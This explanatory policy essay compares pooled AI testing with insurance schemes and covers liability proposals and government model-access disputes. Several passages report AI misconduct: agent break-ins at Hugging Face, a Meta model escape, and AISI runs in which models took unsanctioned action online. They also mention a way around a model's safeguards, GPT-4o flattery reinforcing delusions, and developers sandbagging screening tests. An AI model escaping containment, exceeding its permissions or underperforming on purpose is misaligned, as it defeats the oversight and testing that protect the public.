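The pool should make it easy for developers to return. US federal law, as published on govinfo, allows pension plans to reduce or waive the exit charge for an employer that returns. A returning AI developer could pay its debts, let the pool finish any interrupted test and submit the models it released while it was away. A long ban would harm the public as well as the developer, because the developer's next models would go untested.

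### Washington's request about AISI

In September 2026 the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI, a tester they had been working with, until American agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which summarises a Politico report on the request, a senior official said that the White House wanted to make US systems secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

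Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying the model was available only to some US organisations. Anthropic did not mention the request in that explanation, so the request may not have been the cause. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had now declined twice in a month to submit a model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee but pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

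On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions about the report.

The request was about the order of testing and was not a permanent ban, but the order matters when time is short. If American agencies took the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, and AISI then ran every kind of test, the two reviews would take more than two months, and many developers would skip AISI's.

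A pool can't overrule a government that asks a member to withhold a model, but it can require the member to report the request, and it can make the request public where the law allows. Customers would then know that the developer had not simply refused the test. Governments could also avoid much of the delay by testing at the same time as the pool.

### Ball's argument about licensing

A developer's right to refuse a test means little if the government can block its product in return. In June 2026 Dean Ball, who had earlier proposed legal protection for certified developers, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that this had already happened in the United States. Ball described the executive order's voluntary programme as an involuntary licence in practice, and wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get one. Ball was about to join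 OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome, but presented the argument as a personal view.

The essay relies on two events from that month. In the first, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a public model, and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which it considered narrow and no more dangerous than what other public models could do.

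The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Ball wrote that the administration had revoked public access to Fable, which describes the effect correctly.

The second event was the launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing a report by The Information, adds that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve customers one by one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Altman not to go ahead without approval from more agencies.

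The executive order, however, expressly creates no licence. Administration officials say they want early access to models so that they can identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before the models are widely used. A White House spokesperson told The Information that the government was working with the laboratories on "shared approaches".

The Fable order is weak evidence that the testing programme itself had become a licence, because the order rested on export-control law. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this use of the law as unprecedented. The GPT-5.6 case fits Ball's argument better, because OpenAI was following a request connected with the new programme. That request came two weeks after the Fable order, so it would have been hard to refuse.

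Ball seems too pessimistic in predicting that the government would refuse every general release until it had a safety standard. Within two weeks, Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The government later lifted the restrictions on both models, after Anthropic trained a safeguard that blocked the reported behaviour in more than 99 percent of cases, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 Access After Trump Administration Drops AI Controls*.

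Fixing a specific weakness is a sensible condition for return, but Anthropic had no way to learn of it before losing access. Officials had reportedly raised no objection when the company told them about the planned release. Developers who see this may wonder what they gain by cooperating with government testers.

A pool can reduce that worry by staying out of release decisions and putting the consequences of refusing a test in writing. If a government wants the power to block a model, it should use a separate law with published criteria and a right of appeal. Anthropic objected to the Fable order but supports such a power under a clear and fair legal process.

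### How easy leaving should be

Free exit makes joining more attractive, especially to a developer that suspects its model is dangerous. In the earlier example, a developer with a 10 percent chance of a bad report would join under either rule. Now suppose a careless developer has a 50 percent chance of a bad report, and early results always give it enough warning to leave. The next table shows what joining would be worth to each developer.

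| Chance of a bad report | Free, secret exit | Must finish the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450,000 | $350,000 |
| 50% | $250,000 | −$250,000 |

The careless developer joins only if it can leave. The public may still benefit, because the developer learns about the danger and might fix it. But the developer might publish the model unchanged, and nobody else would know what the testers had found. The Scale AI arrangement carried the same risk, since developers could keep their results private.

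The freedom to take their next model elsewhere also gives members some power over testers who are slow, careless with secrets or too demanding. If leaving were very difficult, the pool could neglect its members.

A pool can keep most of this discipline by letting developers leave between models but not during a test. A dissatisfied company could take its next model to another qualified tester, but the current model's results would still come out. The careless developer might still refuse to join. Giving it time to repair problems would help. If that cut the cost of a bad report from $1 million to $300,000, joining would be worth $100,000 to it even without a right to withdraw. The law would have to require at least the cheap automated tests for developers that still refused.

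Leaving may hurt large developers even if the pool charges them nothing. Ball points out that a laboratory without a certificate could struggle to get insurance or sell to big companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) argues that laboratories might choose government testing to avoid a public backlash and perhaps stricter rules. These pressures are much weaker for a small firm that gives its model away.

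### Leaving after an open-weight release

The rules for leaving matter most before an open-weight publisher releases its model. When Anthropic received the Fable order, it could disable the model for all its customers because the model ran on machines it controlled. If the thirty-person firm had published its weights, no order, expulsion or change of mind by the firm could remove the copies from other people's computers. Leaving the pool wouldn't give the firm any secrecy either, because the pool could download the model and finish the test without permission.

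A developer could also release its weights halfway through a test, and the remaining results would then come too late to prevent harm. The pool should therefore require the developer to keep the weights private until the test ends. In return, the pool should accept a deadline, perhaps eight weeks, after which the developer may publish even if the testers haven't finished. Without a deadline, a slow pool could block a release indefinitely.

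A small firm might be unable to pay a large penalty for breaking this promise, so a law would work better than a contract. A law would also carry less antitrust risk. After the release, the firm could still report incidents, warn users about dangers and submit its next version for testing.

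## Insurance pools and the plans to copy them for AI

A dangerous model from the thirty-person firm could do far more damage than the firm could pay for. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay but can't collect the money. Nuclear power companies have handled a similar problem for decades by sharing their largest risks, and several authors want AI developers to do the same. Their plans are mostly about paying for damage after a disaster, so a testing pool can borrow only parts of them.

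### How an insurance pool works

Suppose 100 breweries each have a 1 percent chance per year of a boiler explosion that would cost $1 million. The average loss is $10,000 per brewery per year, but in any one year a brewery loses either nothing or enough to ruin it. If each brewery pays a yearly premium of $13,000 into a pool, the pool collects $1.3 million a year and pays out $1 million on average. It spends part of the surplus on running costs and saves the rest as a reserve for years with more than one explosion.

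If one explosion makes another no more likely, the pool can calculate how bad a year might be:

| Explosions in a year | Chance | The pool pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Nothing |
| 1 | 37% | $1 million |
| 2 | 18% | $2 million |
| 3 | 6% | $3 million |
| 4 or more | 2% | At least $4 million |

A pool that starts each year with $3 million can therefore pay every claim in about 98 years out of 100. For the other two years, it can buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers), which might cover losses between $3 million and $10 million.

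Ten breweries almost certainly won't explode in the same year for unrelated reasons, but they could if they had all bought the same faulty valve. Insurers call losses that share a cause like this correlated losses. When correlated losses could exceed what private insurers and reinsurers can pay, a government sometimes agrees to cover the losses above a set amount.

A flat premium gives brewers no financial reason to look after their boilers. Suppose a $2,000 yearly inspection halves the chance of an explosion, cutting the average loss by $5,000. With risk pricing, the pool lowers the premium by $5,000 for inspected boilers, so the brewer gains $3,000 by having the inspection. An insurer can also make the customer pay the first part of any loss, or refuse to cover a customer who ignores its safety rules.

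In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when these tools outweigh moral hazard, so that insured companies cause less harm than uninsured ones. Trout expects the best results with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers do little to punish companies for those. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a stake in the answer, but the article also includes cases in which insurers failed to make anyone safer.

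### The boiler owners of Mannheim

On 28 January 1865, a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four other men. According to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history, a crack had left the boiler short of water, and the pressure rose until it burst. An inspector could have found the crack in time. Prussian officials had inspected boilers regularly since 1856, but Mannheim was in the more liberal state of Baden, which had no inspections.

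A year later, 22 business owners founded a society to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the German testing associations that now check cars, lifts and fairground rides. TÜV SÜD, the company that grew out of it, praises the society's founders for organising inspections themselves instead of waiting for the state.

The state still had a large part in the society's success. Few boiler owners joined until 1868, when Baden's trade ministry called on all of them to do so. The society could hire its first engineer, Carl Isambert, only after that. On his first tour, Isambert found badly designed boilers, wedged safety valves, and staff who didn't know how to run the machines. He recorded the problems and explained how to fix them. On his second tour he found far fewer, and a year later he reported that no boiler he had inspected was in immediate danger of exploding.

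Isambert was judging his own work, but explosions fell quickly enough that other regions copied the idea, and Germany had twenty such associations within ten years. For much of that time, engineers had no common standards and decided for themselves what made a boiler safe, much as AI testers do now. Binding rules for testing materials came only in 1881.

The society's first articles provided for both inspection and insurance, so members would have shared the cost if their inspector missed a crack. The society also gave them an engineer whom few could have employed alone, much as members of a testing pool would share a virologist. Koivula and Tlaie, who proposed the AI Assessment Fund, cite the society as a reason to set up testers before the first AI disaster. But the boiler owners set up the society only after a fatal explosion, and most of them joined only after a government decree.

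### Nuclear liability in the United States

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 encouraged companies to build nuclear power plants by limiting what they would owe after an accident. It also makes sure that money is available for victims. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these figures for July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
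| First | Private insurers, in return for yearly premiums | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge, if a court expects the first two layers to run out | The same owners | Up to 5 percent more, about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything further | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed amount |

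The first layer is ordinary insurance. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025. Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls these payments "retrospective premiums" and describes the layer as the industry insuring itself.

If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, private insurers would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners would split the remaining $4.5 billion equally across 95 reactors, or about $47 million per reactor. An owner with a perfect safety record would pay as much per reactor as the owner of the damaged plant. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants, and several AI proposals copy this feature.

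The worst American nuclear accident so far, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, did not require money from the second layer. Insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and later paid wages and legal claims. The payments totaled about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

Price-Anderson provides compensation after harm occurs. It gives plant owners some incentive to be careful, but it supplies no inspectors because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects reactors itself.

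### Terrorism insurance

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers paid about two-thirds of that. Insurers then began excluding terrorism from commercial policies. Congress feared that builders and property buyers would cancel projects they couldn't insure, so in 2002 it created a programme to share losses from future attacks. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains how the programme works.

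Insurers must offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, but customers don't have to buy it. The government pays only after the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism and the industry's insured losses for the year pass $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80 percent of losses above the deductible, until the industry's total insured losses reach $100 billion in a year.

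For example, an insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums and $700 million in terrorism losses would pay the first $200 million itself. The government would pay $400 million of the rest and the insurer $100 million.

The government often has to get its money back. If the industry's own payments are below a set level ($58.7 billion in 2026), the Treasury must recover 140 percent of the federal money that falls within that limit. In the example, if total losses were small, it would collect $560 million through surcharges on commercial policies, including those of customers who never bought terrorism cover.

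The Federal Insurance Office concludes that the programme has kept terrorism insurance available and affordable. From 2003 to 2025, insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism insurance premiums, between 1 and 2 percent of their premiums for the kinds of insurance involved. The programme expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it.

The programme could already cover some harm from AI, such as a cyberattack that terrorists carried out with a model's help. But the law requires that a person acted to coerce the public or the government, so the programme probably wouldn't cover damage to a power grid by an AI agent that was trying to cheat on a test. It also does little to encourage precautions, because the surcharges don't depend on how well a customer protects its buildings.

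### Trout's government indemnity

In an earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the US government insure AI developers directly against disasters too large for private insurers. Developers would have to join if they used more than a certain amount of compute to train a model, adjusted for the efficiency of their methods. They would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would pay the damages they owed after a covered disaster.

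The fee is meant to match the risk. For example, if experts put the chance that a training run causes a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. Trout would get such estimates by surveying independent experts and the developers, probably once a year.

Experts may guess carelessly, and developers have a reason to understate the danger. Trout's remedy is a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which people give their own answer and also predict everyone else's. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The main part of the score is:

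> ln (share of people who gave the answer ÷ share the group predicted)

Suppose 30 percent of experts say that a certain kind of training run is dangerous, but everyone had predicted 15 percent. Each expert who said so scores ln (30 ÷ 15), or about 0.69. The other 70 percent each score ln (70 ÷ 85), or about −0.19. People usually think their own opinion is more common than those who don't share it do. An expert who expects most others to answer honestly can therefore expect to score best by answering honestly too.

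A developer could still gain more from a low fee than from a good score, so the government could ignore each developer's answers when it sets that developer's own fee. Developers might then exaggerate the danger to raise their rivals' fees, or agree to keep all fees low. Trout therefore wants most respondents to be independent and would impose heavy fines for collusion. Trout accepts that the method needs more real-world testing.

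Trout criticises the fees that the government once charged nuclear plants for indemnity. They depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an owner could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant. The fee Trout recommends could have the same fault, because it would be based on compute. A careful developer would pay less only if the survey also covered precautions such as testing.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government adds money so that each project receives:

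> (√first contribution + √second contribution + …)²

If one developer gives a project $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. The formula favours work that many developers find useful, and a shared set of biology tests would fit well if the government counted it as research. The government would have to stop developers from splitting a contribution among subsidiaries to attract more public money.

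Trout's plan would therefore provide compensation after harm and possibly some testing capacity. If the fees reflect precautions, it would also provide an incentive to test. Only the testing capacity and the incentive matter for the very worst disasters because, as Trout points out, a government couldn't pay for human extinction either.

### The three layers of "Reinsuring AI"

Trout would leave private insurers out of the scheme so that the government could set developers' fees itself. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, starts with private insurers and adds two layers above them:

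1. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance.
2. A pool run by the industry would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe.
3. The federal government would reinsure the rare, extreme losses.

To be eligible, a developer would have to meet safety conditions, which regulators could change as the technology developed. Stetler expects insurers to turn good safety practices into standards, and expects the scheme to reveal new dangers earlier. The scheme would provide money after harm and an incentive to test, but it would not supply the testers.

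The middle layer differs from its nuclear counterpart because reactor owners share only the cost of a rare large accident, while AI developers would share losses that happen regularly. If every developer contributed the same amount, a careless one could cause repeated small losses and its competitors would pay for most of them. Contributions would need to rise with a developer's own losses or with bad test results.

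Other authors disagree about how soon such a scheme could exist. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers member-owned pools the next plausible step where companies face similar AI risks. It says a government backstop could absorb the largest losses but has the weakest political support, because no AI disaster has yet forced Congress to act. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also recommends layered insurance modelled on Price-Anderson. It adds that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of frontier models, which no private tester could produce. CAISI's work could then affect what a developer pays for insurance even if the public never saw the results.

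### Friedman's shared liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes using the second layer of the nuclear insurance system without requiring the first. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on the guaranty funds that American states use when an insurance company fails, through which the surviving insurers pay the failed company's claims.

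Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. Suppose a catastrophe costs $50 billion and the developer responsible can pay only $10 billion. Four other developers, with risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10, must cover the remaining $40 billion.

| Risk score | Share of the $40 billion |
|---|---|
| 40 | $16 billion |
| 30 | $12 billion |
| 20 | $8 billion |
| 10 | $4 billion |

If the second developer had lowered its score from 30 to 20, it would have owed $8.9 billion instead of $12 billion. But Friedman suggests calculating the scores from compute, the number of parameters and revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a developer that doubled its testing would owe the same. Adding the results of independent tests to the formula would fix this.

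The main incentive comes from developers watching one another. A laboratory that might owe $12 billion for a rival's mistake has reason to ask how the rival tests its models. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices and outside audits, share safety tools, and perhaps form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Many of the largest American law firms already insure themselves this way, although they compete for clients. Friedman would add an antitrust exemption to the law to protect such agreements.

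Moral hazard is a concern, since a developer could take more risks if its rivals had to share the damages. Friedman answers that the others would pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money. But a bankrupt developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or hostile buyers might acquire its technology. Friedman therefore also considers having the others start paying once damages reach a fixed sum, with the responsible developer repaying them later.

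Friedman also points out that judgment-proof companies already take risks at other people's expense. Victims now bear the resulting losses, and this plan would shift those losses to companies that might have been able to prevent them.

The plan provides money after harm occurs and creates an incentive to test. It could lead to shared testing capacity if developers decided that a joint audit body was the cheapest way to monitor one another, but it doesn't require them to create one.

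### Catastrophe bonds

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose raising money from investors before a disaster happens, through catastrophe bonds like those insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The AI developer pays the investors a high yearly return, called the coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the damage.

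Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year on average. Because the risk is new and uncertain, investors would also demand four to six times that amount as a reward:

> 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%
>
> 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%

If five leading laboratories each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Even $500 million would only match the private insurance at one nuclear site, and it is 0.4 percent of the $125 billion that Friedman gives as the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

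The bond must define when investors lose their money. Using a court judgment as the trigger is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allows faster payment but may not match the actual damage. The trigger could also be total AI losses across the industry, which avoids arguments about blame but weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest a combination in which a measured event moves the money into a protected account and a court later decides whether to release it.

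To encourage safety, the coupon would vary with an independent index of each developer's practices. If a good score cut the rate from 14 to 10 percent on $100 million of cover, the developer would save $4 million a year, nearly 12 times the cost of the thirty-person firm's tests.

The bonds would therefore provide money after harm and a strong incentive to test, but no testing capacity. The index would itself need testers. Reti and Weil name METR, Apollo Research and AISI as organisations whose methods it could use, but all three already have plenty of other work.

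### Crash tests paid for by insurers

Car insurers in the United States fund their own honest car safety tests. A group of them created the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, according to Lawfare, a law and policy publication. University researchers had already shown that crash research could persuade carmakers to fit safer door latches, and the insurers expanded this approach.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) explains why having insurers test car safety works. Nearly every state requires car owners to have liability insurance, so insurers pay when a dangerous car hurts someone. If their tests made a dangerous car look safe, insurers would charge too little to cover it and lose money.

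Weil contrasts this with plans for independent verification organisations, private bodies that governments would license to check AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire them. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme that can approve up to five such organisations. In most of these plans, as in Ball's, the developer chooses and pays the organisation.

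Weil expects this to reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling risky securities could choose the rating agency that gave them the best grade, and the agencies competed for their business. A government could withdraw a lenient AI verifier's licence, but it would need experts able to challenge the verifier's technical judgment, and supporters want private verifiers partly because governments lack those experts.

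Supporters of verification also compare it to a crash test. In the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom, the group that promotes the idea, says verifiers would examine the products themselves as well as checking whether developers had kept their promises. That would be better than developers assessing their own work, but it doesn't answer Weil's objection about who hires the verifier.

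Their best precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, a company that is paid by manufacturers and whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it started in 1894, and that it earned its reputation while it answered to them. Weil also argues that the present arrangement works because a faulty kettle usually burns the person who bought it, so buyers look for the mark, whereas a dangerous AI model can hurt people who have never used it.

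Weil would therefore require frontier developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer could employ specialists or hire an outside tester, and the tester would answer to a company that loses money if the assessment is wrong. Policies would last a year and cover the whole developer. A large new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment, which is when a test is most useful for an open-weight publisher.

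Weil accepts that the incentive weakens for extreme catastrophes, which would bankrupt the insurer too, and favors keeping public oversight for those risks. But many precautions help with both extreme and smaller harms. Better containment during tests, for instance, might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face and would also matter in a much worse escape.

Of the plans described here, Weil's would do most to create testing capacity:

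| Plan | Who pays | What triggers payment | Testing capacity | Money after harm | Incentive to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout: government indemnity | Developers through fees, then taxpayers | A covered disaster | Some, if tests count as research | Yes | Yes, if fees reflect precautions |
| Stetler: three layers | Developers, then the industry, then the government | Liability claims, by size | No | Yes | Yes, through safety conditions |
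| Friedman: shared liability | The other frontier developers | Damages the responsible developer can't pay | Only if developers choose to create it | Yes | Yes, including pressure from rivals |
| Reti and Weil: catastrophe bonds | Investors, in return for developers' payments | A court ruling, measured event or industry loss | No | Yes, but little at first | Yes, through the coupon |
| Weil: compulsory insurance | Insurers, in return for premiums | A successful claim | Yes, insurers would hire testers | Yes, up to the policy limit | Yes, through premiums and conditions |

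### The strongest case for the comparison

A testing pool can work like an insurance pool even if it never pays for a disaster, because the cost of testing is itself a risk that developers can share. In the earlier example, 30 smaller developers each needed automated tests costing $41,640, and six of them then needed further tests costing $300,000. Nobody knew beforehand which six. If each developer has a one in five chance of needing the further tests, the pool can cover the average cost with a premium of:

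> $41,640 + (0.2 × $300,000) = $101,640

A firm that could pay this premium but not the full $341,640 could afford a full test. If the models' results are independent, the chance that more than ten developers need the further tests in a year is about 3 percent. A reserve of $1.2 million, enough for four extra models, would be sufficient in nearly every year.

Sharing the cost also gives developers less reason to submit a model that does badly on purpose. A developer that pays for its own testing owes another $300,000 if its model scores high on the screening test, while one that has already paid the premium saves nothing if its model scores low.

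A pool can also pay for things that no single member would buy. In an essay for LawAI, a legal research institute, Trout gives the example of a fireproof house, which protects its neighbours as well as its owner. The owner ignores the benefit to the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from it. A new set of virology tests is similar, because a pool could use it on every member's models.

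Insurers need the information that such tests produce. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that the main reason they can't price AI risks is that they can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check this kind of information. A testing pool that ran the same tests on every member and kept the results could give AI insurers a way to check. Insurers could then offer the lower premiums that Koivula and Tlaie suggest for tested companies, which would give even careless developers a reason to join.

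The last step would be to make the testing pool pay for its own mistakes. Trout's 2025 article recommends a compulsory mutual insurer that covers a few major developers, and only for catastrophes. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns alone, because then nobody else's money would depend on that developer's safety. If the mutual also ran the testing pool and let smaller developers buy cover, a missed danger would cost all its members money. The virologist who examined the thirty-person firm's model would then work for the people who would have to pay if the examination was careless, much as Isambert did in Mannheim.

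## Where the insurance comparison fails for frontier models

A mutual insurer that also ran a testing pool would pay for disasters and look for dangers before a release. A testing pool on its own only looks for dangers. Much of what makes insurance work depends on paying for disasters, so the comparison fails in several places, though not always to the testing pool's disadvantage.

### Money after a loss and work before one

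When a brewery's boiler explodes, the other breweries' premiums pay for the damage. A testing pool doesn't share losses this way. If its testers miss a danger in the thirty-person firm's model and someone uses the model to make a virus, the firm owes what it would have owed without the test, and the victims can't collect from the pool or its other members.

Defenders of the comparison can answer that insurers provide expertise as well as money. Many large companies could cover their own losses, but they buy insurance partly for the inspections and advice. Trout calls this gain from expertise the "specialization effect". A testing pool offers the same gain, and its members also share the uncertain cost of further tests.

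A testing pool resembles an insurer's inspection department, but an insurer pays for its inspectors' mistakes. A pool with no insurer behind it keeps its levy after a mistake and loses only some of its reputation, so it needs another penalty for bad work. Its funders could, for example, hire outsiders to retest a few models each year and replace the pool's managers if the pool had missed too many problems.

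### Losses that strike together

An insurance pool becomes more predictable as members join, provided that their losses are largely independent. Suppose a pool has *n* members, and each member's yearly loss has a standard deviation of σ, a measure of how far it usually falls from the average. The correlation between any two members' losses is ρ, which is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average loss per member (its standard deviation squared) is:

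> σ²[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ]

The first term in the brackets represents the members' separate bad luck and shrinks as more of them join. The second represents the bad luck they share, which keeps the variance from falling below σ²ρ however many members the pool has.

In the brewery example, σ is about $100,000. The next table gives the standard deviation of the average loss per brewery.

| Correlation (ρ) | 5 members | 100 members |
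|---|---|---|
| 0 | $44,700 | $10,000 |
| 0.05 | $49,000 | $24,400 |
| 0.5 | $77,500 | $71,100 |

If the correlation between members is 0.05, expanding a pool from 5 members to 100 halves the uncertainty. If the correlation is 0.5, the same expansion reduces uncertainty by only 8 percent, and the 100 members spread their risk about as well as two uncorrelated members would.

There are only a few leading AI developers, and they train similar models with similar methods, often on the same chips and much of the same text. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may therefore defeat another's. Companies that adapt the same open-weight model can all inherit its faults. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for an AI insurer, adds that three companies provide about 60 percent of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, and that one court ruling could increase what every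 developer owes.

The correlation is probably higher still among the customers of a single developer. Three developers supply more than 80 percent of business deployments, so one fault could reach thousands of companies at once. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that it reinforced some users' delusions, then withdrew the update a week later. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* points out that a fault like this needs no outside trigger, such as a storm, and has no obvious scale of severity. CSIS concludes that a thousand policyholders who depend on one model amount to one large policyholder.

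Insurers call this build-up of linked losses accumulation risk, and they can't yet measure it for AI. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), the mathematical tools are mature, but there have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate how closely extreme losses move together. Modellers have to borrow figures from cloud outages and faulty software updates. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends detailed disaster scenarios, each with estimates of the losses insurers should expect once in 100 or 250 years. It also recommends that insurers map how many AI agents rely on the same developers, cloud companies and software tools, which nobody tracks systematically.

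The risk may be smaller than the formula suggests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that developers offer several families of models that fail in different ways, that most companies building on these models keep a backup from another developer, and that rapid updates can remove a shared flaw before anyone exploits it widely. Insurers have also survived linked losses. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, yet Trout reports that cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4 percent of their premiums. Insurers had limited their losses partly by excluding or capping the worst cases.

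### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers are now protecting themselves from AI in the same way. CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions during the year. One, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone could end a customer's cover.

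Insurers that ask permission for an exclusion may not use it, and AIG says it has no current plans to apply its own. But coverage already has wide gaps. CSIS reproduces an analysis that compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance and found that the insurance excluded the risk in 90 of the 112 combinations.

Specialist insurers sell AI policies, but these usually pay no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, from its own funds, to settle a single copyright case. CSIS considers linked losses an important reason insurers won't offer the leading laboratories more.

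A testing pool pays no claims, so a disaster that struck all its members couldn't bankrupt it the way it could bankrupt an insurer. But the exclusions make it harder to find an insurer to back the pool, and its members' shared weaknesses cause a different problem.

### When every developer needs a test at once

Suppose a pool receives 24 models a year and employs two testing teams, each of which takes a month to test a model. If two models arrive at the start of every month, none of them has to wait.

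Developers don't space their releases evenly. A company may rush a release to answer a rival's launch, or several may finish training after the same new chips become available. If all six of a quarter's models arrive on its first day, the yearly total is still 24, but the last two in each group wait two months.

A discovery that affects every model is worse. If researchers find a new way around safeguards and the pool has to recheck all 24 models from the past year, the job takes six team-months, because each recheck takes one team a quarter of a month. Two new models still arrive each month, but the pool does the rechecks first because people are already using the older models.

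| Situation | Longest wait with two teams | Longest wait with three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Two models arrive each month | None | None |
| Six models arrive each quarter | 2 months | 1 month |
| Two arrive each month, and the pool must recheck 24 | 3 months, permanently | 2 months, with the queue gone by the sixth month |

With two teams, the pool spends three months on the rechecks and can then only keep pace with new arrivals, so every later model also waits three months. A pool sized for average demand has no spare time to clear a backlog.

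Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026. Within three weeks of Hugging Face disclosing the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Meta reported a similar escape by one of its models. CSIS reports that AISI then announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Anyone who had tested a similar model before July had good reason to test it again.

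An insurer prepares for a bad year by saving money or buying reinsurance. A testing pool can't store a virologist's time. It could sign contracts with outside testers for busy periods, but a discovery that affects every model would send everyone else to the same testers in the same week. Hiring a third team would be more reliable. Four specialists at $150 an hour would cost about $1.2 million a year, and the pool would need only two-thirds of its staff for testing in a normal month. Staff could use the spare time to write new test tasks, which the pool needs anyway.

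Rules can also reduce the rush. Developers could book tests when they start training, and the pool could recheck the most dangerous models first. For open-weight models already in circulation, a quick public warning might be more useful than a recheck.

### Prices without a record of losses

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, and disasters caused by frontier models are too rare to provide a record. If each of five leading developers had a 1 percent chance of a disaster every year, they would have one about every 20 years. Even if nothing went wrong, it would take about 60 years to show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance was below 1 percent:

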